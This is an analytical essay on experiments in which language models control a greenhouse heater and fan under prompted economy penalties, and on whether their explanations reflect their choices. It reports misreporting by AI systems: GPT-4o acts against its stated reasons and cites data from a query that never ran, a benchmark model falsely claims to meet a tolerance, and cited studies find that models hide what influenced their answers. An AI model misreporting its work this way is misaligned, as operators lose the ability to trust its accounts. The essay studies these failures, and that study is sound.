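Qwen-3 used the fan less under the fan penalty, and its average error stayed close to 0.1 °C, so most of the fan use it cut must have been unnecessary. GPT-4o cut its fan use further and then cooled the box too slowly after each peak, so it also cut some fan use it needed.

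GPT-4o's decision to leave both actuators off when the box was 5 °C too hot suggests why. The room and the setpoint were both at 20 °C, and GPT-4o wrote that the temperature would naturally fall towards the setpoint, so the fan was unnecessary. But the simulated box would have stayed at 25 °C as long as the fan was off. Running the fan would have brought it within 1 °C of the setpoint in about 40 minutes.

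The prompt states that the fan lowers the temperature and the heater raises it, but not what happens when both are off. GPT-4o's assumption was reasonable, because warm boxes in cool rooms normally cool down, though this one doesn't. But the decision is poor evidence of how GPT-4o weighed sparing the fan against accuracy, since it apparently expected the box to cool without the fan. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the box holds its temperature when both actuators are off would show whether GPT-4o still chose to spare the fan.

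GPT-4o was also inconsistent about natural cooling. With the same fan penalty and room, but with the box exactly at its 25 °C setpoint, it again turned everything off, with the explanation that no heating or cooling was needed. A box that drifts towards room temperature would have needed some heat to stay at the setpoint. Both answers relied on an assumption about the box that made doing nothing good enough.

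The readings should gradually have corrected the mistake during a run, because a model that waits for the box to cool will keep getting the same temperature reading. The slow cooling after each peak fits a controller that waits first and uses the fan later. A decision half an hour into the fan-penalty run is also consistent with this. The box was 0.12 °C too warm, and GPT-4o set the heater to half power, expecting the cooler room to bring the temperature down slightly, but at half power the simulated box warms by 0.13 °C a minute.

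### Would a real box have cooled by itself?

The physical greenhouse would probably have cooled on its own, but not quickly. In Rasheed and colleagues' worked examples, GPT-4o used two forecasting tools to predict the temperature with the heater and fan both off, starting from 27 °C in a room at 23 °C. The neural network predicted 26.80 °C. At that rate, assuming the forecast covers ten minutes, a gap of 5 °C would take more than five hours to shrink to 1 °C, so waiting would have been a poor plan there too. The other tool predicted that the box would warm to 27.60 °C. That could reflect heat still coming off the ceramic heater, or it may be an error.

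How Østensen and colleagues fitted the simulation doesn't settle the question either. They estimated the fan's strength from minutes when the fan was on and the heater off, and attributed all of the cooling to the fan, including any heat lost through the walls. They estimated the heater's strength from minutes at full power with the fan off, so wall losses lower that estimate. The fit has no term for cooling with both actuators off, which is the case GPT-4o was reasoning about.

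The fitted heater is also surprisingly weak. If its rated 100 W warmed only the air in the box, the temperature would rise by about 33 °C a minute, more than a hundred times the fitted rate. The researchers attribute the mismatch to uneven temperatures inside the box, but the walls probably matter more. They are 8 mm plastic and should weigh about 16 kg, so warming them by a degree takes over a hundred times as much heat as warming the air. Warm walls would keep heating the air after the heater switches off and would also lose heat to the room. The real box therefore needs some heat when the setpoint is constant, and it cools somewhat even without the fan.

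### The same request in the physical greenhouse

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed and colleagues tested five versions of a GPT-4o controller on the real box, each with and without the fan penalty. One version worked from the prompt alone, one could look up earlier runs in a database, and three could try out settings on a forecasting model before choosing. All five used the fan less when the prompt included the penalty. Several also used less heat on average, as one would expect if the heater no longer had to replace heat that the fan blew out.

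The database version, like the prompt-only one, already used the fan little and changed little. The three versions with a forecasting model clearly cut their fan use, and their tracking error grew in the periods when the setpoint fell. Rasheed and colleagues explain that the fan is the main means of cooling, so a controller that avoids it "runs out of good actions". Any natural cooling in the real box was evidently too slow to keep up with the falling setpoint.

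The penalty prompt also dropped the demand that the temperature match the target "exactly", which could by itself explain some of the lost accuracy. But loosening the target should have made tracking worse during rises too, and the researchers report the loss only for falls, which suggests that sparing the fan contributed to it.

No version was best on both accuracy and actuator use. The database version and one of the forecasting versions, both without the penalty, were the most accurate, and the prompt-only version with the penalty was close behind. The penalty may even have made the prompt-only version slightly more accurate, since the paper doesn't list the run without it among the best, but the sensor's uncertainty is too large for the difference to mean much.

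In the real box, too, some actuator use seems to have been unnecessary for accuracy. In *Hybrid Modeling*, Rasheed and colleagues describe a controller trained by reinforcement learning that, without a penalty, ran the fan for the whole experiment and therefore had to heat continuously. The best GPT-4o version tracked the setpoint about as well as the MPC controller but used the heater and fan more. With the penalty, GPT-4o used the actuators considerably less, with no significant loss of accuracy. Since MPC had achieved similar accuracy with less actuator use, much of the use GPT-4o cut was probably unnecessary.

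However, some of the apparently wasted fan use had a benefit, because the controller that ran its fan constantly kept the temperature smoother than the others did. MAE doesn't measure smoothness separately, so running the fan less may make the temperature less steady even when MAE doesn't increase.

According to a caption in the same paper, the penalised MPC controller struggled to follow the setpoint because it didn't heat enough when heat was needed, although the main text describes its performance as similar to before. Some underheating is inherent in this kind of cost function. Squared error barely penalises the first hundredth of a degree, so a controller that is penalised for all heating will always accept a small error to use slightly less heat. A rule that used economy only to break ties between equally accurate options would stop reducing heat once further cuts increased the error.

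### Do "promptable objectives" work?

Rasheed and colleagues conclude from the results on the physical box that "promptable objectives do work", which is right in a modest sense. If the added sentence had no effect, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five versions used less fan. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the five versions share one model and one box. Still, an operator who asks GPT-4o to use the fan less can reasonably expect it to do so.

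It's less clear that the sentence gave the model a second objective to weigh against the first. Cutting fan use that doesn't improve accuracy requires no weighing, since anyone who values economy at all would do it. A much weaker request, such as "don't run the fan for no reason", might have produced most of the saving.

The prompt-only version is the hardest to interpret. It may have changed little because it had little to cut, but the result would have been the same if the model had mostly ignored the sentence. Rasheed and colleagues see an advantage in this version being the least sensitive to changes in the prompt, but that would be a drawback for an operator who wants to set objectives through the prompt.

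The three forecasting versions are better evidence for the claim, even though they lost the most accuracy. They reduced fan use in periods when doing so made them less accurate, so the request led them to cut more than wasted fan use. The prompt doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in fan use, so there is no way to judge whether they gave up the right amount.

Reanalysing the recorded runs could answer more of this question without new experiments. Splitting each run into periods when the setpoint rises, holds and falls would show how much of the fan saving came from periods that needed no cooling. For the simulated box, one can also calculate the minimum heating and fan use needed to follow the whole setpoint profile. Any saving that took use below that minimum must have reduced accuracy.

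## Does a simulator or a record of past runs help a model balance the two aims?

GPT-4o left the fan off in an overheated box because it predicted that the box would cool by itself. A short forecast would have corrected this error before the model chose a setting. The NTNU researchers gave their models a prediction tool and a database of earlier runs to help with such predictions. The tool takes a planned series of heater and fan settings and returns the temperatures they would produce. The database lets the model look up what another controller did.

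A simulator or a record of past runs could reveal heating that serves no purpose. It's less obvious that either helps when less heat means a colder box, because the model then has to decide how much the heat matters.

### Propose, simulate, revise

Østensen and colleagues gave Qwen-3 and GPT-4o, their two best models, a prediction tool that solves the heat balance for the next ten minutes. The model submits ten heater values and ten fan commands, one pair per minute, and gets back the predicted temperature for each minute and the error at the end. In the prompt, they limit the number of tries and instruct the model to adjust its plan based on the result.

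This resembles MPC, except that a language model compares two or three plans instead of an optimiser searching systematically. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of predictors for language-model agents, describes shallow lookahead as light on compute but short-sighted, and a ten-minute forecast is short for this box. Full heating closes a gap by only about 2.6 °C in that time. If the box starts 5 °C too cold, every plan that heats less ends the forecast further from the setpoint, even though 80% power would reach it only about five minutes later than full power. The forecast also ends before the setpoint falls at twenty minutes, when the fan will have to remove the heat.

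One published decision shows this pull towards heating. With the box at 25 °C and the setpoint at 30 °C, Qwen-3 chose 80% power without the tool and full power with it. Its stated reason was that full power had reduced the error most so far. The remaining error it cited, 4.74 °C, is the error after one minute of full heating, and more heat always looks better over so short a period.

Two longer logs show how the loop runs. Qwen-3 started at 25.79 °C, with the setpoint due to reach 26.74 °C ten minutes later. GPT-4o started at 26.85 °C, with the setpoint about to level off at 27 °C. The table gives heat in minutes at full power. The rows marked "calculated" use heating and cooling rates inferred from the logs. The models did not simulate the last plan in each group.

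| Model | Plan | Heat | Fan | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | First simulation | 8.2 (inferred) | 0 min (inferred) | +1.16 °C |
| Qwen-3 | Second simulation | 8.2 | 3 min | +0.41 °C |
| Qwen-3 | Adopted plan | 7.75 | 3 min | about +0.3 °C (calculated) |
| | Heater at 37%, fan off | 3.7 | 0 min | about 0 °C (calculated) |
| GPT-4o | First simulation | 4.7 | 0 min | +1.06 °C |
| GPT-4o | Second simulation | 3.7 | 10 min | −1.55 °C |
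| GPT-4o | Adopted plan | 3.9 | 2 min | +0.34 °C |
| | Heater and fan off | 0 | 0 min | −0.15 °C (calculated) |

The published log omits the settings of Qwen-3's first plan, but that plan's error of 1.16 °C is almost exactly what the second plan's heater settings would produce with the fan off. The first plan would have left the box too warm, and Qwen-3 therefore seems to have kept the heater settings and added three minutes of fan, although turning the heater down would have worked better.

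GPT-4o tried a plan that ended too warm, then one that ended too cold, and settled on one in between. That is a reasonable way to search, but every plan kept the heater running for the full ten minutes. Leaving both actuators off would have given an average error of about 0.13 °C over that time, against roughly 0.20 °C for the adopted plan. The adopted plan was therefore not Pareto-efficient, and GPT-4o could have improved on it without an exchange rate between the two aims. The simulator did not reveal the better option because it forecasts only the plans that a model submits.

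These are two decisions out of several hundred, and neither model appears to have been told to use the heater sparingly. If GPT-4o had been, it might well have tried a plan without heat.

### The runs with and without the tool

Østensen and colleagues report a clear improvement over whole runs when the model has the tool. Without it, Qwen-3 used the heater and fan heavily, and the temperature frequently overshot and undershot. With it, the temperature was smoother, the fan came on intermittently, and the heater ran at a much lower duty cycle. They also plot GPT-4o's runs but discuss only Qwen-3's, and they give no error or usage figures for either model.

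The comparison seems to have been run without a penalty instruction, so it may not show that a simulator helps a model balance accuracy against economy. The researchers present the tool separately from the penalties, and the explanations published for these plans never mention a priority on saving. A controller that stops overshooting needs less fan use and heating anyway, so the savings could be a by-product of better tracking. Testing the balance would take four runs per model, with and without the tool and with and without the penalty sentence.

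The version without the tool is also an odd baseline. Qwen-3 overshoots in it, even though it was the most accurate of the five models, and fairly economical, when it chose one action at a time. The published plans suggest that planning ahead explains the difference. Even without the tool, both models were given the coming setpoints and wrote plans for several minutes ahead. In one such plan, the box starts at its setpoint of about 25.9 °C, and Qwen-3 raises the heater from 82% to 100% over ten minutes with the fan off. Carried out in full, that plan would leave the box about 1.5 °C too warm.

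The paper doesn't specify whether the software carried out all ten actions or only the first before asking for a new plan. If it carried out all ten, the model would have gone ten minutes at a time without feedback, which would explain the overshoots. In that case, the tool may have fixed a problem that the long plans created. The published results don't establish whether the planner with the tool beats the simple one-step version.

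According to the tool prompt, the tool returns a cost along with the predicted temperatures and the final error, but Østensen and colleagues never define this cost, and the printed outputs don't include it. If it measured only tracking error, it would add little. If it also penalized heater and fan use, as the group's MPC can, then whoever programmed the tool had already decided how much temperature error to accept to save a minute of heating. The objective would then no longer come only from the prompt, and a well-balanced plan might depend more on the cost than on the model's reading of the prompt. The published explanations for the tool runs cite errors but never a cost, so the model probably based its decisions on the errors, though publishing the cost function would remove the doubt.

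The forecasts were probably also more accurate than they would be in a real installation, because the simulated box and the tool appear to follow the same equation, which would make the predictions exact. When Rasheed and colleagues tested four predictors against measurements from the physical greenhouse, the plain heat balance was the least accurate overall.

### Forecasts for the real greenhouse

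For the physical box, Rasheed and colleagues used predictors trained on 15 recordings totaling about 53 hours. These predictors included the neural network and the hybrid tool that GPT-4o consulted when choosing among four heater settings. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type designed for sequences.

Without a penalty, these tools led GPT-4o to use a wider range of heater settings, but they didn't reliably reduce the error, and some versions kept oscillating near the target. The researchers conclude that the tools mostly changed how GPT-4o controlled the heater. This result is more modest than the one from the simulated box, though the simpler baseline and imperfect forecasts could explain much of the difference.

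With the LSTM, GPT-4o had the right numbers but still made the odd choice of 80% power. That setting is described in the published record as the closest to the 30 °C target, but it missed by 1.07 °C, while full power missed by 0.08 °C. The prompt ranked minimal fan use first and accuracy second. None of the four candidates used the fan, so they tied on the first priority, and GPT-4o should have chosen full power for its accuracy.

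GPT-4o's stated reason was that full power might overshoot and require cooling at the next step. Avoiding an overshoot is a legitimate way to avoid running the fan, but 0.08 °C is far below the sensor's half-degree uncertainty, and the controller could have turned the heater down a minute later. The reason also doesn't fit the claim that 80% came closest. Rasheed and colleagues condensed these records for publication, so the false claim may be theirs and not GPT-4o's, but the choice of setting is hard to defend either way.

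A similar error appears in *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which models tune physics simulations while trying to limit computation. In one heat-flow problem, a model reduced the error to 0.000307 and wrongly reported that this met the tolerance of 0.0003. It had spent its attempts on small, unsystematic changes to the grid spacing, while the computation required rose about a thousandfold. Feedback from the simulator did not ensure that the model compared two numbers correctly or weighed error against computation.

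GPT-4o did better in the greenhouse with the hybrid predictor. Given the same four candidates, it chose full power, which is correct under the stated priorities, even though this prompt lacked the extra line about matching the target "quite well". The difference in forecasts probably explains the better choice. The hybrid's forecast for full power was 1.1 °C lower than the LSTM's and fell short of the target, so it predicted no overshoot.

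Neither case required GPT-4o to trade accuracy against fan use, because the box needed warming and running the fan doesn't help with that. Decisions made when the setpoint falls would be more informative, since that is when the assisted controllers lost accuracy under the fan penalty, but the paper doesn't include any.

### Looking up what another controller did

The database gives the model examples instead of forecasts. GPT-4o searches it by writing queries in SQL, a standard database language. In one successful case, the box was at 27.1 °C and the target was 27.34 °C, again with fan use as the first priority. The prompt directed GPT-4o to an MPC run from 1 March 2025. GPT-4o used one query to find the run's start and end times and another to fetch the readings. In all five rows of the published sample, the fan was off and the heater was between 42% and full power. GPT-4o set the heater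 to about 30% and left the fan off.

The title of the retrieved run contains "control_penalty". If the run came from Rasheed and colleagues' MPC controller with penalties on heater and fan use, the decisions shown to GPT-4o already reflected a numerical trade-off, so the sentence in its prompt was not the only source of restraint. The examples would also have favoured less heating, although the user had asked only for less fan use.

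It would have been difficult, however, to tell from the retrieved rows how much error the MPC controller accepted in return for less heat, because the query fetched the temperature, heater setting and fan state but not the setpoint. One row shows full power at 27.3 °C, which is sensible if the target was 30 °C but wasteful if it was 27.3 °C. GPT-4o didn't copy that row, although its temperature was almost the same as the new target. It reasoned that higher settings had gone with larger temperature rises in the past, so a small rise needed a lower setting. It used the record to learn how the box behaves, which a simulator can also show.

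In a second, less reassuring case, GPT-4o had to raise the box's temperature from 28.4 to 31 °C, but the query for the readings never ran. GPT-4o still set the heater to 75%, turned the fan on, and cited historical data in support. Rasheed and colleagues call this a hallucination and note that the settings resembled GPT-4o's recent actions. They suggest that the software should refuse to act unless the query has returned at least one row.

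The prompt in this failed case contained no request to save anything, but pointed to the same penalised run. If the database version generally consulted that run even in its no-penalty tests, it would have had frugal examples from the start, which might explain why adding the penalty sentence changed its behaviour so little. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't list which runs the database version consulted. If it is right, the penalty also influenced the "without penalty" condition.

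Checking for an empty result also wouldn't catch a wrong one. Østensen and colleagues give a later example in which the database search covers the same six hours, to the second, but the summary shows the heater off and the fan on throughout, the opposite of the earlier sample. The earlier sample is more believable because its temperatures rise to 30.3 °C, which the box could hardly reach with the fan on and no heat.

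The model in the later case recognised that it needed some heat to get from 25 to 28 °C and proposed heating at half power, but it kept the fan on to circulate the air. At the simulated box's rates, those settings would hold the temperature at about 25.3 °C in that 22 °C room. The prompt had introduced the retrieved run as an example of good control.

### Putting a price on the forecast

Even exact forecasts and a complete list of options would not establish how much extra heat use a given rise in temperature justifies. The hybrid predictor can show that going from 80% to full power uses a quarter more heat and leaves the box 0.14 °C warmer, but not whether that rise is worth the extra heat.

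Some designs take the final choice away from the language model. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes one in which the model proposes several action sequences, a cost function scores them, and the controller executes the one with the lowest cost. The relative weight of the two aims is then set in the cost function, where an engineer can inspect and change it. How the model interprets "as little as possible" affects only which sequences get scored.

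*Mimir* (2026) is an irrigation controller built around a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model has at most three rounds to propose and revise a plan, then ordinary software scores the candidates by simulation and applies safety checks. The model never operates the irrigation directly. *Mimir* measures success mainly by a control cost and reports water use separately, because using less water can simply mean a more stressed crop.

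Scoring alone wouldn't have fixed GPT-4o's ten-minute plan, because GPT-4o did not propose the better option of leaving everything off. Mimir's software also builds candidates by fixed rules after each proposal, and in the greenhouse such a rule could have added that option.

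## Do models' explanations show whether they are balancing the aims?

The greenhouse prompt told the model to explain each action briefly. If a model accepted a slightly colder box in return for less heating, it could have said so in its explanation. The heater and fan settings alone can't show whether it made that trade-off, because the same settings fit several readings of the instruction.

The reply format puts the explanation before the heater and fan values. Language models write from left to right, so the explanation can influence the action, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Østensen and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect the process that produced the action. They instead judge whether the explanations are plausible and fit the action and the state of the box.

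### Five ways to judge a reason

The researchers compare the explanations on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What a good explanation does | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to misinterpretation | Gets the effects of the heater and fan right | Gemma-3 fails consistently, Phi-4 Mini occasionally |
| Coherence | Matches the action | Qwen-3 and GPT-4o always, Mistral occasionally, the two smallest models rarely |
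| Depth | Goes beyond "too cold, so heat", for instance by discussing trade-offs | Qwen-3 most often, then GPT-4o; Mistral and Phi-4 Mini occasionally; Gemma-3 rarely |
| Cohesiveness | Connects the actuators' effects, the error and the goal | Qwen-3 and GPT-4o do; Phi-4 Mini rarely; Gemma-3 does not |
| Temporal reasoning | Considers how the temperature will develop | GPT-4o most often, then Qwen-3; Mistral occasionally; the other two almost never |

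The researchers rank the models' explanations from Gemma-3, the weakest, through Mistral and Qwen-3 to GPT-4o, but they report no scoring procedure, second rater or count to support this ranking. They don't explain how they placed the points on a radar chart of the five models' profiles, and they leave quantitative measures of explanation quality to future work. They conclude that explanation quality correlated strongly with control performance, but give no coefficient. The two rankings differ at the top, since they judged GPT-4o's reasoning best but Qwen-3 tracked the setpoint best.

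GPT-4o's actions did not always match its explanations. Half an hour into the fan-penalty run, it noted that the heater had been at 0.40 and proposed reducing it slightly, but set it to 0.50. In a ten-minute plan for a box about 1.5 °C too warm, it proposed cutting the heater to zero, but started the plan with the heater at half power and the fan on.

None of the five dimensions measures whether a model balances the two aims. Discussing trade-offs is only one possible sign of depth, so a model could do well on all five without weighing heat against accuracy.

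### Noticing, understanding and weighing

An explanation could show that the model noticed the penalty instruction, understood the physics, or weighed the saving against the error. The appendix to the greenhouse paper includes 40 explanations for decisions under a penalty, eight per model, which is enough to check for each of these separately. The table shows how many mention saving at all.

| Model | Names the actuator to spare | Mentions only energy | Mentions no saving |
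|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In total, 27 of the 40 explanations mention saving, compared with one of the 20 in the matching tables without a penalty. The explanations from four of the five models therefore clearly reflect the instruction. Gemma-3's explanations never mention it, yet either penalty was enough to stop the model running the fan when the box was at its setpoint. The extra sentence can evidently change an action without appearing in the explanation.

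A competing aim can also appear in a model's explanation without changing its action. When the box was 5 °C too cold, Mistral gave the same explanation with and without the fan penalty, except that it added "while minimizing fan usage" under the penalty. It chose the same settings both times, which was harmless because the fan was already off. When the box was 5 °C too hot, Mistral turned the fan on in both conditions, and under the penalty it listed the need to minimize fan use among its reasons for doing so. In the same state, Phi-4 Mini wrote that it would "increase heater to reduce temperature" and set the heater to full power, with or without the penalty. The penalty only added a few words about sparing the fan to its explanation.

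Under the *heater* penalty, however, Phi-4 Mini proposed cooling that same hot box with the fan and set the heater to 1%. It got the physics right under this prompt but backwards under two others, so a single correct explanation is weak evidence that a model understands the box.

Mistral's worst decisions show a different problem. Half an hour into the heater-penalty run, with the box about 3 °C too cold, it turned on the fan "to reduce the temperature" and added that the large error called for more aggressive action. It was right about what a fan does, and its action matched its explanation, but the box needed heating. Østensen and colleagues describe this behaviour as a hallucinated attempt to raise the temperature with the fan, but both of Mistral's printed explanations for using the fan in a cold box give the aim as lowering the temperature. The explanations are useful here because an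 average error of 6.5 °C can't show whether a model is wrong about what a fan does or about which way the temperature needs to change.

None of the 40 explanations specifies how much error the model accepted in return for how much saving. The closest are from the two strongest models, half an hour into the heater-penalty run.

Qwen-3 wrote that the box was 0.4 °C below the setpoint and, in the next sentence, that it was 0.2 °C below. The actual gap was 0.22 °C. The first figure may be an error from preparing the table rather than Qwen-3's mistake, because the same sentence opens the explanation printed for its no-penalty decision, where 0.4 °C was correct. Qwen-3 then raised the heater from 0.10 to 0.12, which it called a minimal adjustment in line with the priority on saving heat. At that setting the simulated box warms by about 0.03 °C a minute, so closing the gap would take about seven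 minutes even if the setpoint stayed the same. Accepting that delay is a trade-off, and probably a sensible one, but Qwen-3 mentioned neither the delay nor the heat it would save.

GPT-4o's box was at 26.77 °C, with a setpoint of 26.83 °C. The model reported an error of zero and turned the heater off to save energy. Both temperatures round to 26.8 °C, so rounding alone may explain the mistake. The decision was reasonable, since an error of 0.06 °C hardly matters and the model could correct it a minute later. But with the error given as zero, the explanation contained no trade-off between holding the temperature and saving energy.

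Words such as "moderate" make the exchange rate even harder to see. For a box 5 °C too cold, Qwen-3 called a heater setting of 0.50 moderate under the fan penalty, but gave no figure for the heat it would save or the delay it would cause. Without a penalty, GPT-4o reasoned that such a large error called for a high setting, and chose 0.80. Under the fan penalty, it cited the same "significant error" in favour of a moderate setting and chose 0.50, without explaining what had changed. Qwen-3 did explain its own cut to 0.50 as a way to avoid excessive energy use, although the fan was the only thing it had been asked to spare. It apparently took the request as one for general restraint.

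### Does written reasoning reflect what drives an answer?

Researchers usually test whether models explain their reasoning honestly by planting a hint in a question and, if it changes the answer, checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In earlier tests, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

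These rates cover the long working text that reasoning models produce before they answer. The short explanation in a greenhouse reply is more like the answer, and answers disclose influences less often than working text does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the working text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, while in 0.5% only the visible answer mentioned it. The study detects mentions by keyword, which can't distinguish admitting an influence from repeating a phrase, so the exact figures may be somewhat inaccurate.

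*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning isn't necessarily irrelevant to its answer just because it leaves out a hint. The hint can influence the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them. In one example, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which leads it to the hinted answer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the text affects what a model does in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had models move through simple grid worlds. When they transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act, its action followed the transplanted text.

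How much the written reasoning affects the answer probably depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that it can otherwise be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. Choosing a heater setting for a box that is 5 °C too cold takes little reasoning, so a model might well settle on 0.50 without relying on the sentence it writes first, though nobody has tested this in the greenhouse.

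Hints are also a rather indirect way to study trade-offs. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, one of the greenhouse models, on 5,000 example choices, such as which condo to buy. The choices covered 100 kinds of decision, each with randomly generated weights for five attributes. They then asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute and compared its answers with the weights they estimated from its new choices. The correlation was 0.54. For decisions with no trained-in preferences, it was 0.46, so the reports accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the weights. Training the model to report the trained-in weights raised the two correlations to 0.74 and 0.71.

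GPT-4o can report its weights to some extent, but without training to do so, its reports are a poor substitute for measuring them. Østensen and colleagues also asked only for a brief explanation, not for weights.

Unprompted reasons can understate or overstate how much a factor influenced a model's choice. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among hotels with randomly varied attributes to measure how much each attribute influenced the choice. The attributes a model named most often were broadly the influential ones, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But the models almost never mentioned a hotel's position in the list, which affected their choices. One model also mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand had very little effect across the models. Asking for the reason before the choice barely changed the estimated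 weights. The comparison was exploratory, and eight of the eleven models retested made identical picks on every repeat despite randomised sampling, which is unusual enough to call for replication.

### From a correct reason to a balanced action

Even an accurate explanation may not lead to a well-balanced decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played poker and wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in, the rule for comparing the two, and its decision. Its action contradicted its written decision in only 0.7% of cases. More often, the decision didn't follow from the model's own numbers and rule. These lapses made up about a third of the errors Wang could interpret, and in 99.5% of them the model was too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced the lapses from 13.9%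 to 6.8% of decisions.

Coherence, as the greenhouse researchers define it, mostly tests the step from explanation to action, which rarely failed in Wang's experiment. The greenhouse study can't test the step that failed more often, because its models never stated a rule for trading off error against heat.

A test of newer models is closer to the greenhouse problem because the models must balance the risk of a shortage against the cost of preventing it. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and wrote a rationale with every order. Sea freight cost $4 a unit, air freight $15, and each missed sale $20. Each model named 84% to 88% of the hidden disruptions, such as port congestion, usually within a week. On a scale where 0 matches a simple reordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 matches a statistical reference policy,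 GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, then ordered 80 more units even though demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already on their way. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion but ordered too little. Some of the models' shortfall against the reference policy could still come from a lack of knowledge, since the policy had the true probabilities of each disruption and the models had only a description in words. But judged by their diagnoses alone, the four models would have seemed about equally good.

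Explanations can help an operator catch errors such as Mistral's error with the fan, and if they never mention a penalty instruction, that is worth looking into. But they are a poor way to confirm that a model is striking the intended balance. Asking the model for figures that can be checked against later readings would help, such as the temperature it expects in ten minutes, the error it is willing to leave, and the heat it expects to save. GPT-4o's mistaken report of zero error was easy to catch because it could be checked against the temperature and setpoint.

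Operators also need to compare a model's stated tolerance with its behaviour. If a model writes that it will accept half a degree of error to save heat, the operator can present the same box at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 °C below the setpoint, several times each, and see at which temperatures the heater comes on.

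## Do explicit weights, rankings or formulas in the prompt work better than plain words?

An operator who doesn't want the model to choose its own tolerance can state one in the prompt. Other ways to make the request more exact each settle a different part of the decision. The table applies six forms of the request to a greenhouse with a setpoint of 28 °C.

| Form | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves to the model |
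|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wish | "Hold 28 °C and go easy on the heater" | The direction of the saving | How much colder is acceptable |
| Ranking | "Saving heat comes first, accuracy second" | Which aim wins a conflict | Whether the order is strict, and what counts as a tie |
| Weights | "80% accuracy, 20% saving" | Relative importance, once both aims have a scale | The scale |
| Threshold | "Stay within 0.5 °C, then use as little heat as possible" | The acceptable error | How to stay within the band, and what to do when that is impossible |
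| Formula | "Minimise squared error plus 4 × duty cycle" | The exchange rate | The forecast and the search for the best setting |
| Rule | "Heater on below 27 °C, off above 29 °C, otherwise no change" | The action in every state | Reading the numbers correctly |

Percentage weights mean little without a scale for each objective. Suppose a model has to choose among the same four heater settings that GPT-4o was once given, and it scores them with 80% weight on squared error and 20% on duty cycle. If it measures the error in degrees Celsius, the exchange rate λ is 0.25 and full power is best. If it measures the error as a fraction of a 5 °C range, λ is 6.25 and half power is best.

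Training can give percentages a fixed meaning. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" with models trained to follow them. But the system prompt also includes an instruction to prefer the objective with the higher weight when the two conflict. Taken literally, this instruction turns the weights into a ranking, so 80/20 means the same as 60/40.

A threshold in degrees has no such scale problem. It also suits users who care mainly about staying within limits. According to *CAPO* (2026), a paper on prompts for language-model agents, adjusting weights to correct a violation of one limit often causes a violation of another. But a threshold may save less heating than its author expects. Holding the simulated box at 27.5 °C instead of 28 °C saves about two minutes of full heating in total, because the box loses no heat through its walls.

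People who can't put a number on a trade-off can often choose between two outcomes. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses these choices to narrow down the weights that fit a person's preferences. In the four-setting example, someone who prefers 28.43 °C at half power to 30.08 °C at full power has a λ above about 4.9, and can put that number in the prompt.

### Writing the objective as a formula

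Marom (2026) argues for formulas in *UtilityMax Prompting*, using the example of a trading agent that should maximise profit at a "medium" level of risk. The model has to guess what "medium" means. Marom accepts that more careful wording could partly solve this, but prefers to state the objective mathematically.

The user first lists the outcomes that matter as variables, then writes a utility function, which turns those outcomes into a single score. The model has to find the answer with the highest expected utility, the average score weighted by how likely each outcome is. Marom restricts the method to formulas that split into sums of products, so that the model can estimate each part separately. With two independent outcomes X₁ and X₂, the simplest version is

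$$O(a) = E[X_1 \mid a] \times E[X_2 \mid a]$$

where E[X₁ | a] is the value of X₁ that the model expects if it gives answer a. The prompt instructs the model to list candidate answers, estimate both expectations for each one, multiply them, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Multiplying the scores for different aims lets one low score greatly reduce the total, while adding them lets a high score make up for a low one. To choose between the two, Marom suggests imagining a candidate that fails one requirement completely but does well on all the others. If that candidate should be ruled out, the requirement should multiply the score. Otherwise, it should be added.

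In the greenhouse, a plan that uses no heat and leaves the plant at room temperature is probably unacceptable, while one that holds the setpoint with a lot of heat is still acceptable. Accuracy would therefore multiply the score and saving heat would only add to it, the reverse of the order in the NTNU prompt. The choice matters because if accuracy were multiplied by the unused share of heater power, running the heater at full power would score zero, however cold the box was.

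Marom tested the method on film recommendations using MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. The model saw the first 100 films that a user had rated and recommended ten of the next 50, without seeing the genres or ratings of those 50. A recommendation counted as correct only if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

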